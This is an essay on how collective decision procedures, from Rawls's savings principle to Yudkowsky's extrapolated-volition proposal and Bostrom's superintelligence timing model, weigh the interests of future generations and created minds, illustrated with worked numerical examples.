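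A resident can consistently give each generation half the weight of the one before it. If she also believes that a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant, she has to give up either the discounting or that belief, and consistency alone does not determine which.

Partiality is even harder to remove. Yudkowsky would set aside Fred's wish to kill Steve because Fred hopes to outgrow his hatred. Few mothers hope to outgrow their special love for their children, and most would think less of themselves if they did. A procedure based on what people want to be like will therefore preserve much of their partiality.

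People sometimes wish they cared more about strangers. A woman who thinks the government should consider the ninth generation, but forgets about that generation whenever she votes, may wish she remembered it. The machine would then act on the concern she aspires to, not just the concern she has. This is probably the best reason to expect more concern from extrapolated people than from real ones. It doesn't show how much more, because someone can want to remember the ninth generation without wanting to treat its members as her equals.

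Yudkowsky also expects people to improve by arguing with one another. He points out that black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus within living memory, and he asks which of our own ordinary practices would horrify us if we had thought further. Neglect of later generations could plausibly be one. But black Americans took part in the argument about the buses, and much of the progress came from their protests. Only living people would take part in the extrapolated argument, so nobody born in 2300 could explain what the leak had done to her.

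Even if long reflection produced strong concern for remote people, the machine might not act on it much. Under Yudkowsky's original rules, a wish loses force if the person as she is now would find it hard to understand, and a wish to do something loses force faster than a wish to prevent something. If our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely for reasons we cannot follow, the machine should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop us from destroying any. By the same rule, such concern for the seventeenth generation might stop the town from using the clay pit but do little to make it save more.

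People's views about how many people there should be may contain no mistake that knowledge and reflection could correct. The couple with the farm already know what will happen if they keep it or sell it. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether total or average wellbeing matters, without agreeing. The machine is supposed to leave a choice open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, which seems sensible for trivial matters. But if it leaves open whether to create new minds, whoever can create them will decide.

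### A vote on creating and torturing minds

Yudkowsky describes a way extrapolation could go badly wrong, which he calls "a real possibility". If only 20 per cent of people are nice, or would become nice if the machine extrapolated their wishes, the other 80 per cent might approve a rule that lets anyone with computing power do what they like with it, "including creating innocent sentients and torturing them". The rule would disadvantage only those of the six billion voters who care about fairness, so it would pass.

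The majority in this case may understand exactly how much the minds will suffer, and may have thought about it for centuries without coming to care. Ordinary selfishness would keep them from voting to torture one another, but none of them expects to become one of the created minds, and the minds cannot vote.

Whether the rule passes depends on how the machine counts. If it counts strength of feeling as well as numbers, avoiding harm to the voters isn't enough, because even a little opposition would defeat the rule if the majority gained nothing from it. Suppose there are 100 voters and each opponent objects with a strength of 1. The table gives the total strength for and against the rule.

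| Gain to each supporter | 10 opponents, 90 supporters | 20 opponents, 80 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 to 10, passes | 16 to 20, fails |
| 0.05 | 4.5 to 10, fails | 4 to 20, fails |

With ten opponents, the rule passes if each supporter gains more than about 0.11. Neither total includes the minds' own suffering. If owners tortured a million minds instead of a thousand, the vote would still be 18 to 10 unless the ten opponents objected more strongly to the larger number. If the minds could vote and each opposed its own torture with a strength of 1, nine of them could defeat the rule.

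Yudkowsky is more cautious about making things happen than about preventing them. This might help the minds, but that depends on how the machine frames the question. Caution favours the minds if the question is whether to allow torture, but the owners if it is whether to interfere with what people do on their own computers.

Arbital's page on the proposal gives a more hopeful argument about animals. Once a superintelligence can supply whatever else people want, few would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority who strongly objected should be able to prevent it. This is like the case in which each supporter gains only 0.05. Much of the harm people do to their descendants may be similar. The town's residents want to avoid giving up 30 units, but none of them wants the wells to leak. If a machine could build the vault for almost nothing, a few people who cared about the seventeenth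 generation would be enough to get it built.

Counting strength can also empower malice. In a note added to the page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a criticism by Thomas Cederborg of a bargaining scheme in which one person, picked at random, decides everything if the talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome would be good. If the talks fail, each of the others can expect

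0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

The other voters would do better to accept a deal worth nothing to them than to suffer the threatened hell, so the 1 per cent could demand the whole future in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules the scheme out. These voters at least have reason to object, since the hell is meant for them. If it were meant only for minds that did not yet exist, selfish voters would have no reason to give up anything to prevent it.

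### The contributors' check

In 2004, Yudkowsky did not want to rule out the torture of created minds in advance. He thought a programmer who adjusted the procedure until it gave the right answer would in effect be taking over the world. He would let the programmers refuse to run the machine, or let a Last Judge refuse, but he would not let them edit the result.

The later Arbital page describes a more elaborate safeguard, using a hypothetical case in which 90 per cent of humanity would, even after extrapolation, approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. Their enjoyment of this power would outweigh the minority's objections. In that case, the machine would proceed in stages.

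1. It works out what all living people would want.
2. It works out what the project's contributors would want, giving more weight to those who contributed more, and lets them approve or reject the first result. They cannot amend it. The machine also removes any thought of holding out for something better, so that they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.
3. If they reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again. This time it discards the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
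4. The contributors vote on the new result. If they reject that too, the machine shuts down safely and its builders think again.

The reason for the third stage is that anyone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others has no good complaint if they treat him the same way. In the 18-to-10 vote, the machine would have to discard more than forty of the ninety supporters to defeat the rule.

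This safeguard protects the contributors from having built something they would find monstrous, but it protects created minds only if the contributors care about them or the filter removes enough of the people who don't. The contributors may well care more than average, since they chose to extrapolate everyone's wishes rather than only their own, though they are also the people most likely to own a great deal of computing power.

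Human descendants gain less from it. A resident might treat her neighbours fairly, love her children and give no thought to anyone born after 2200. Whether the filter would discard her indifference depends on whether "others" includes people who do not exist yet, which the page does not specify. The contributors' vote is unlikely to catch it either, because they are looking for horrors and would not see one in an outcome where people now alive do very well and people in 500 years inherit somewhat less than they might have.

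### Leaving out women, animals or the young

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, imagines two narrower versions of Yudkowsky's proposal, one in which the machine extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose laboratory built it, and another in which it extrapolates only men's wishes. On reflection, the executive or the men might want to count everyone's interests equally. We would still reject both versions, because there is a real chance that they would not, and the people left out would then suffer. Moret argues that extrapolating only human wishes exposes animals and digital minds to the same danger.

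Moret thinks the danger is greater for non-humans. People tend to care most about those who are close and similar to them, and they already inflict immense suffering on farmed animals for the sake of taste. If men had treated women the way people treat farmed animals, we would have even less trust in what men would want on reflection. People may also be unable to tell whether digital minds suffer.

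Moret also reports an opposing view from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell argues that human preferences already include animal welfare, and that a machine pursuing those preferences with more foresight than people have might protect animals well enough. He also finds it hard to justify building a machine that cares about animals directly, since it would care about them more than humans do.

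Russell's first argument is more convincing for human descendants than for animals, because people do not exploit their descendants the way they exploit farmed animals. Harm to later generations is usually a by-product of something else people want, and it often results from not looking far enough ahead, which a machine with more foresight could correct. Moret's evidence from factory farming is therefore a poor guide to how people would treat their descendants, though it is worrying evidence about how they would treat created minds.

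The comparison with the chief executive applies better here because it doesn't depend on the species of whoever is left out. Suppose the machine extrapolated only the wishes of people over sixty. Most of them love their children and grandchildren, and they would probably look after younger people fairly well. Younger people would still object, including those with devoted parents. A thirty-year-old's interests may conflict with her mother's over pensions or housing, and her mother's love doesn't make her mother an impartial judge. Future people are in a similar position relative to everyone now alive, except that nobody in the base will know most of them.

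Russell's second argument assumes that living people's concern is the right measure of how much a machine should care. That may be reasonable for a household robot deciding how much of its owner's money to spend on the cat. But someone who thinks a girl born in 2300 has a claim of her own will not fault the machine for caring about her more than living people do.

Moret proposes that the machine act on the extrapolated wishes of all existing sentient beings, and add new ones as they come to exist. This would probably stop the torture of created minds soon after it began, because the victims would count immediately. It would do less for a girl who joins the base only after the wells have been leaking for years. Moret also concedes that trying to include every sentient being could backfire. People who wanted a machine for humans alone might resist, and a machine that valued digital minds but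 misjudged their suffering might create vast numbers of miserable ones.

### Voters who may live for centuries

The residents have little selfish reason to care about a leak in 500 years because they would all be dead by then. A superintelligence might change that by curing ageing. It might also kill everyone, so living people have a great deal at stake in deciding whether and when to build one.

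Bostrom examines that decision by counting only the interests of people who already exist. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years, but there is a probability *x* that launching it kills everyone at once. A launch increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

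which is true whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that the limit falls to 33 per cent if success would add only 20 years.

Waiting may still be worthwhile if research is making the launch safer. Let p₀ be the risk if people launch today, and r the continuous rate at which that risk falls. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The best time to launch is then

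t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If it starts at 20 per cent, the best delay is about eight months. In both cases, the chance that the launch kills everyone is still about 19 per cent when the time comes. Beyond that point, the living would lose more by dying of ordinary causes while they waited than they would gain from a safer launch. If they discount later years of life at 3 per cent a year, the delays rise to 11.3 years and 2.6 years.

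Bostrom adds that the probability of doom could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. By this measure, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than a certainty that 97 per cent of people die. The two cases differ enormously for later generations, because roughly 250 million people survive in the second and can have descendants, while humanity almost certainly ends in the first.

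Bostrom does consider love for relatives. A grandmother may accept a later launch for the sake of a grandson who has time to wait, but the grandson may want an earlier one in time to save her. Bostrom thinks such feelings may be "roughly a wash" overall. When a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that ordinary people want happy lives for their children, the reply was again that people want the same for their parents. This symmetry holds only among the living. We may care about a great-grandchild who will be born in 2100, but that child's concern for us can't offset ours, because the child has no say.

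Bostrom mentions in a note that people may have preferences about future generations, but he does not model them. To see what difference such a preference would make, suppose each person values humanity's surviving the launch, whether or not she lives to see it, as much as 1,400 years of her own life. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, adding this preference raises the best delay from 9.4 years to about 17 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 per cent to about 8. With more knowledge, voters could learn how dangerous the machine is and how quickly research is making it safer, but not how many years of their own lives humanity's survival is worth.

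Binder (2021) had already found, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, that people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole. But some people whose lives are at stake don't want to gamble. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, at 58, has less time to wait than most, but he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65 and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and that a full answer would have to consider other important factors.

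If the launch succeeded, the residents would see the clay pit differently. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years and a constant risk of death, each would have about a 70 per cent chance of being alive in 500 years. If they still lived in the valley, they could expect to lose about 70 units to the leak, so out of self-interest they would give up 30 to build the vault. Their long lives would therefore lead them to protect the seventeenth generation, which parental love could not do. But the same problem would arise with later harms, because a resident would have less than one chance in a thousand of living to see a leak in 10,000 years.

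Long-lived people would also compete with later people for resources. Suppose the valley can feed 1,000 people and its population is steady. If people live for 80 years on average, twelve or thirteen children are born each year. If they live for 1,400 years, there is room for only about five births every seven years, or about 360 over five centuries instead of 6,250. Perhaps nobody has a complaint about never being born, but the few children who are born will grow up among people centuries older than themselves who own the land and hold most of the votes.

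These residents may want successors less than people with ordinary lifespans do. The people Scheffler describes need others to finish a cure or carry on a tradition after they die, whereas someone with 1,400 years ahead of her can do much of this herself.

Howarth's corn example shows how the residents could conserve the whole stock and still leave nothing for newcomers. Under equal shares, each generation ate 70 units and left the stock intact for the next. If the first generation stays indefinitely, it can keep eating those 70 units without running the stock down. Any children must then live on corn that their elders give up. Better-informed elders would understand this, but they would eat less only if they cared enough about the children.

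## What a direct seat or a trustee would add

Children with seats of their own would not depend on how much their elders cared about them. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to give future people this kind of standing, some of which do not require anyone from the future to be present.

### Wanting earlier generations to have saved

When Rawls gave up the heads-of-families assumption, he went back to parties who are contemporaries and look after only their own interests. But he added the condition, in a passage Picchio quotes, that they "must want all previous generations to have followed" any savings principle they agree to. They ask what share of their society's product they would be prepared to save at each level of wealth if every generation followed the same schedule. Rawls credited Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, as well as English, with this approach.

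The condition removes the option that caused the problem in the 1971 version. In the earlier example, a generation that saves gives up 10 units and the next one gains 15, so a party does best if her predecessors saved and she does not. Under the new rule, if she wants her predecessors to have saved, she must save too, and she ends up with 5 units. If she refuses, she has to accept that they may have refused as well, which would leave her with nothing. She saves out of self-interest, so her choice doesn't depend on whether she has children or how fond she is of them.

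Rawls's rule uses what we would want from past people to work out what we should do for those who come after us. According to Pontin (2019), in *The role of previous generations in the just savings principle*, the philosopher Brian Barry thought it absurd to call our relations with past people just or unjust, since we can do nothing for them. But the rule does not require anyone to benefit the dead.

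Unlike parental love, the rule can also deal with harms that skip generations. Suppose a town lasts for a hundred generations and each has its own toxic waste to store. A vault costs the generation that builds it 30 units. A clay pit costs nothing but takes 100 units from the generation living seventeen generations later. Each generation's losses are then:

| | Generations 1 to 17 | Generations 18 to 100 |
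|---|---|---|
| Everyone builds vaults | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone uses clay pits | 0 | 100 |

Parents who give each generation half the weight of the one before would choose the pit. A different party might have to pick the rule she wanted her predecessors to have followed, thinking she was equally likely to belong to any of the hundred generations. She would expect to lose 83 units from pits and 30 from vaults, so she would choose vaults even if she cared only about herself.

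Pontin sees another advantage in looking backwards. We know who earlier generations were and what they left us, but we have to guess who will live later and what they will need. He points to a lawsuit in which young Americans complained that their government had denied them climate "protections afforded to previous generations". The plaintiffs compared their climate with one that earlier people had enjoyed, so they did not have to predict anybody's needs. Pontin admits that the comparison is complicated, because the coal that damaged their climate also helped to make their country rich. The past is also little help with hazards that our ancestors never faced, such as radioactive waste, though we can still ask what we would have wanted them to do with it.

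### The generation that inherits nothing

The first generation to save gets nothing in return, and the parties don't know whether they belong to it. Arrhenius and Andersson credit the philosopher Stephen Gardiner with pressing this objection to Rawls's later rule.

Picchio replies by examining more closely how the parties would reason. He assigns each generation a level of income and wealth under different principles. Rawls's principle requires saving only until just institutions are secure, which takes three generations in the example.

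| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody saves | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Saving stops once institutions are secure | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Saving never stops | 1 | 3 | 4 | more than 5 |

If the parties used the maximin rule, they would look only at the worst position in each row and choose not to save, because 2 is better than 1. Picchio argues that maximin is the wrong rule here. Rawls recommended it when people cannot estimate probabilities, have little to gain beyond what maximin guarantees, and might otherwise face an outcome they could hardly accept. Picchio thinks the parties cannot estimate the probability of being the first generation, because they do not know how many generations there will be. But they have much to gain from saving, and being first would be disappointing rather than intolerable, since poor generations would have to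 save little under the principle.

He therefore proposes *maximax*, which selects the option with the best possible outcome. The parties would choose Rawls's principle over no saving, because 5 is better than 2, but they would prefer the third row to both. Picchio accepts this and concludes that, contrary to Rawls's own view, his method supports economic growth in every generation.

Maximax has an obvious drawback. Under it, the parties should choose a principle that keeps every generation at 1 except the last, which becomes extremely rich, because that principle's best outcome is better than any other's. Picchio answers that the parties cannot imagine themselves as the last generation. People can find out that they are the first to start saving, but hardly ever that nobody will come after them, and Rawls thinks of society as cooperation that continues from one generation to the next.

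This rules out a plan that enriches only the last generation, but not a plan that holds the first ten generations at 1 to make every later generation richer than it would be under Picchio's principle. A party could find that plan attractive without imagining the end of the world. If incomes can keep rising forever, none of these plans has a best outcome to compare.

The parties may not need maximax. In Picchio's figures, saving makes the first generation worse off by 1 unit and every other generation better off by at least 1. Even a party who has no idea how many generations there will be knows that only one of them is the first. To choose saving, she needs to think only that she is more likely to be in a later one.

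Picchio limits his argument to saving. Applied to the waste, maximax would wrongly favor the rule that allows clay pits, because the best possible outcome is to live under that rule in one of the first seventeen generations, who pay for no vault and inherit no leak. But his own conditions rule out maximax here. It applies only if there is no possible outcome that a person could hardly accept, and drinking from a poisoned well is probably such an outcome. If the parties fall back on maximin, they compare a loss of 30 with a loss of 100 and choose vaults.

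Rawls's original assumption, that people care about their descendants, did not have this difficulty with the first generation. Affection works best as a motive between neighbouring generations, when people give something up for children they will know. His later rule does not give people that reason, but it covers generations too distant for anyone alive now to picture.

### Seats for people from different generations

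The post *Jane English on Rawls and duties to future generations* explains how English dealt with a problem that arises when the parties come from different generations. If later generations will be richer, saving takes from the poor to give to the rich, which Rawls's theory forbids. English wanted only the best-off members of an earlier generation to save, and only for the worst-off members of later ones, after they had done all they could for the poor of their own time.

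Suppose the poor of one generation have 10 units each, the rich have 40, and the poor of the next generation will have 15. Under English's principle, the rich should first help the people with 10 units. If they can do nothing more for that group, they should save for the people who will have 15. Those with 10 units never have to save anything. The principle can also allow an earlier generation to borrow to help its poor and leave well-off people in a later generation to repay the debt.

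English expected saving on these terms to be slow. She pointed out that oiling a machine or writing down knowledge takes far less effort than rebuilding the machine or rediscovering the knowledge, so the better-off could still help their successors a lot by doing a little. But a society that started at subsistence level might never have a duty of justice to begin the accumulation that leads to centuries of progress. She thought this was correct, because people may have good reasons to want progress and culture that have nothing to do with justice.

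Hubin's suggestion of hiding from the parties that they are contemporaries would have a similar effect. A party voting against saving might be voting alongside her own great-great-grandmother, whose vote would affect what she inherited. She might lose 15 units if the others also refused to save, so she would have a selfish reason to vote for saving. In this sense, future people's interests could be represented without giving them a seat, because parties who don't know their place in time have reason to protect later generations, just as parties who don't know their wealth have reason to protect the poor.

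Hubin did not adopt this solution for his own parties, who know which generation they belong to. Mogensen still considers it an unsolved problem for the later Rawls what motive the parties have to save, and what they should do when their choice affects how many people will live.

### Whether a government may save more than its citizens want

Economists have disagreed about whose preferences should determine how much a government saves. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) lists Arthur Pigou (1920) among those who would count future generations, and Stephen Marglin (1963) among those who would count only the preferences of people now alive. Pigou regarded the state as a trustee for the unborn as well as for its present citizens, with a duty to protect natural resources from reckless use. Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government acts on the preferences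 of its current members.

Marglin's view offers an attractive explanation of where a government gets its authority. If the residents of a town would each like to save 20 per cent of their income for later generations, and officials take 40 per cent because people in 2300 would want it, the residents can fairly ask who authorized the officials to do that. The view also allows more for later people than it may seem to, because a government that follows it can still overcome the isolation paradox by making everyone save as much as they would all agree to.

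But we do not usually think that a democracy may treat people who have no vote however its members prefer. The residents could not justify sending their waste into the next valley by saying that nobody there is a citizen of the town. Marglin's principle is more plausible when people are deciding how rich to make their successors than when they are deciding whether to poison them.

### What a small direct weight can change

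Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and social discounting*, show that living people can care about their descendants and still be best served by a plan that ruins most of them. In their model, people's needs vary from one generation to the next, and only they know how much they need. A government that wants to help those in need has to stop everyone else from claiming help too, which it can do by giving a family more now only if the family accepts less later. Since parents care about their descendants, a cut to the descendants' income can serve as the penalty.

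If the government counts only the welfare of the first generation, including that generation's concern for its descendants, the best plan leads to *immiseration*, in which inequality grows without limit and everyone's consumption tends towards zero.

Nearly everyone can become poor while the total stays the same, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that in each generation a family's consumption either rises by half or falls by half, with equal chances. The average never changes, but a family that has one rise and one fall is left with 1.5 × 0.5, or 75 per cent of what it started with. After ten rises and ten falls, it has less than 6 per cent. Almost everything is held by a few very lucky families, and their number shrinks over time.

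Farhi and Werning then let the government value later generations directly as well, with a weight that is positive but shrinks towards zero the further away they are. This is enough to make family fortunes tend to return towards the average, stabilise inequality, and prevent anyone from being trapped in misery permanently.

The first generation cares about its descendants in both cases. It accepts the ruinous plan because that plan serves its own interests and concerns as well as any plan could. The model is highly simplified, and no real government uses great-grandchildren's incomes to keep people honest. But the model counts against the assumption that the best plan for loving ancestors must be tolerable for their descendants.

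### How patient a fair planner has to be

Feng and Ke study a further difficulty with asking only the living, which is that they disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose Ruth gives each generation 0.9 of the weight of the one before it, and Tom gives it 0.5. A planner who averages their views will give the next three generations these weights:

| | Present | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
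|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Tom | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The average falls by 30 per cent at the first step, by about 24 per cent at the second and by about 19 per cent at the third. Because the percentage drop shrinks at each step, the planner will make plans that she later wants to change. Today she gives generation 2 about 76 per cent of the weight of generation 1, but when generation 1 is in charge and she averages again, she will give it 70 per cent. Economists had already found that a planner can generally use a constant rate and also defer to the living whenever they all agree only if she adopts one person's preferences and ignores everyone else's.

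Feng and Ke avoid this by requiring their planner to follow a unanimous preference only if everyone in the present generation and every later one shares it. If everyone alive wants to use up the aquifer, the planner may still refuse, because people born later would object. They prove that such a planner can use a constant discount rate and still give some weight to every person in every generation.

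They also work out how patient she has to be. If everyone has the same tastes, she only has to be more patient than the least patient person. But people's tastes generally differ, and then, over a long enough period, she has to be more patient than the *most* patient person.

To see why, suppose that Ruth cares only about woodland and Tom only about roads. Any weight the planner gives Ruth includes Ruth's concern for woodland in later generations, which shrinks by a tenth with each generation. The planner also adds some weight for the later people who will enjoy the woods, so the total must shrink more slowly than Ruth's concern. Since the planner discounts everything at the same rate, the weight on roads must shrink just as slowly. Tom's concern gives the next generation's roads a weight of only 0.5, but the planner can raise this above 0.9 by adding a little more than 0.4 for that generation's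 own interest in them.

Feng and Ke take their result to support a discount rate close to zero. Whether it does depends on how patient the most patient resident is. Building a vault to prevent the leak in 500 years requires a weight above 0.93 at each step, so if Ruth is the most patient resident, a planner only slightly more patient than she is will not build it. But in a large population, somebody is likely to have concern that hardly fades, as about a fifth of the Americans in Law and colleagues' survey did. The planner then has to be more patient than that person.

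### Counting the same person twice

Once later people have seats of their own, their welfare counts twice, in their own totals and in Ruth's through her concern for them. Feng and Ke mention that some economists would leave people's concern for later generations out of the planner's sum.

Suppose every generation gives the next one's whole welfare half the weight of its own (*b* = 0.5). If only the living have seats, the weights halve with each generation, as in the earlier calculation. If every generation has an equal seat that also represents its concern for its descendants, later generations get more weight. Generation 1 gets 1.5, made up of 0.5 from its parents and 1 from itself. Generation 2 gets 1.75, made up of 0.25 from its grandparents, 0.5 from its parents and 1 from itself. If each seat represents only how well that generation's own members' lives go, the weights are equal.

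| | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the living have seats | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Everyone has a seat, and concern for descendants counts too | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| Everyone has a seat, and only their own lives count | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights in the middle row approach 2. A leak that takes 100 units from the seventeenth generation would therefore count as a loss of almost 200, and the town would have to build a vault even if doing so took 150 units from the living, which is more than the leak would take from anyone. With *b* at 0.9, the seventeenth generation would count about eight and a half times as much as the present one. The living would have to give up more if family feeling were stronger, although they would owe later people no more than before.

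The same thing can happen among people alive at the same time. A child with four grandparents who each care half as much about her as about themselves would have a weight of 3, while an orphan would have a weight of 1. The orphan was given a seat so that the weight of her interests would not depend on whether anyone loves her. To achieve that, the planner has to leave other people's concern out of the sum for both children.

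What happens to people who care about others still counts. If a child falls ill, her grandmother's sleepless nights make the grandmother's own life worse, so they belong in the grandmother's total. Her wish that the child should do well is left out, since the child's own seat already covers that. With a leak in 500 years, there are no sleepless nights to count. Ruth can still leave her descendants more than the planner requires, out of her own share.

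### Asking someone to speak for them

Weights have no effect unless somebody applies them, and future people cannot check whether anyone has. One solution is a *trustee*, a living person whose job is to argue for the interests of people who cannot be present.

Researchers in Japan have tried this under the name Future Design. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2017) describes a laboratory game in which each "generation" was a group of three people. Each group could take a larger sum of money, which left later groups with less to choose from, or a smaller sum, which did not. In some groups, the researchers asked one member to negotiate on behalf of later groups. Of these groups, 60 per cent chose the smaller sum, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

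The later groups were strangers, so family feeling cannot explain the difference. The trustee was also only one of three members and had to persuade the others. The reason the role had such a large effect is less clear. The trustee may have made good arguments, or everyone may have guessed from the assignment what the researchers hoped to see. On these figures, four in ten would still choose the option that leaves later people with less.

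The idea has also been tried outside the laboratory. In 2015, the Japanese town of Yahaba held workshops on its long-term plans in which some residents spoke as themselves and others as people living in 2060. But 2060 was only 45 years away, well within the range of ordinary parental concern, and many of the participants' children will still be alive then. A trustee for the people who will drink the town's water in 500 years would represent people whom fewer residents already care about.

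#### Not knowing what they want

A trustee has to decide what to ask for. Arrhenius and Andersson's worry about primary goods applies here, since any list of what people need will come from today's ideas. They add that this would breach a principle Rawls valued, that his theory should be neutral between citizens' different ideas of a good life. A list drawn from today's ideas is not neutral between today's citizens and those of 2300.

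A defender might answer that some ideals last, such as the belief that people are free and equal. Arrhenius and Andersson reply that people can keep an ideal but interpret it quite differently. Rawls thought free people can stand back from their aims and revise them, whereas the philosopher Michael Sandel holds that our communities give us some of the aims that make us who we are. A trustee who followed Rawls might protect people's freedom to leave a community, while one who followed Sandel might protect the community.

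This is a reason for trustees to be modest, but not a reason to do without them. An affectionate great-grandmother does not know what people will want in 2300 either, and she is more likely than an official to assume they will want what she wants. Brandstedt, who finds several revisions of the original position unsatisfactory, proposes adding sustainability to the list of primary goods. That would at least keep options open without a detailed guess about how later people will use them, and in the case of the clay pit the trustee hardly has to guess.

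#### Nobody to dismiss the trustee

Unlike a lawyer's client, future people cannot dismiss a trustee who neglects them, complain about her or tell her that she has misunderstood them. Only living people can dismiss her, and she may have to oppose their wishes. They might appoint somebody who always agrees with them, or dismiss her the first time she costs them money. A trustee may also use the role to promote her own politics, by claiming that people in 2300 would support whatever she favours.

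A trustee would be no less accountable to the unborn than parents are, but she would be responsible for a whole town's descendants, so her powers need limits. The town could let her delay or veto decisions that would cause severe and irreversible harm, but give her no say over the school timetable or the colour of the buses. It could also require her to publish her reasons, so that residents and courts could judge whether she was protecting basic needs or pursuing a private cause. She would then have power over the clay pit, where her case is strong, but little opportunity to impose her tastes.

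This also shows what a trustee adds to a well-meaning electorate. The ten residents who cared about the leak in 500 years had to use all their votes to stop it. A trustee with a veto would leave them free to vote on the hospital, and she would have a duty to act even if none of them cared.

#### Outvoted by the future

As Arrow noticed, future people may outnumber the living by so much that equal weights leave the living with almost nothing. This happens in Howarth's corn economy, which has a stock of 140 units. If satisfaction again rises with the logarithm of consumption, and a planner maximizes the total satisfaction of eighteen generations, weighted equally, the first generation eats about 8 units, which is below subsistence. Each later generation eats twice as much as the one before, so the eighteenth eats about a million.

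This problem can also arise under the rule for all generations. Suppose every generation has to plant the same share of its corn, and a party thinks she is equally likely to belong to any of the eighteen. She would want every generation to have planted about 89 per cent, which leaves the first with 15 units. Hubin noticed a similar danger. If parties might belong to a generation with too little to live on, each has a reason to insist on an impossibly strict savings principle, because stricter saving would increase the number of generations that have enough.

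However, these results come from adding up satisfaction, not from giving later people seats. A planner who gave every generation a seat but gave priority to the worst-off would choose Howarth's equal shares of 70 units, no matter how many generations followed. Picchio's parties would also reject extreme saving, because the first generation could hardly accept it.

A town that appoints a trustee can avoid the problem more simply by giving her one vote, or one veto, however many people she represents. The town then does not have to work out how many people there will be in 2500, which partly depends on its own decisions. But a trustee for ten people would have the same power as a trustee for ten billion, and if she has only one vote among many, the living can still outvote her whenever they agree.
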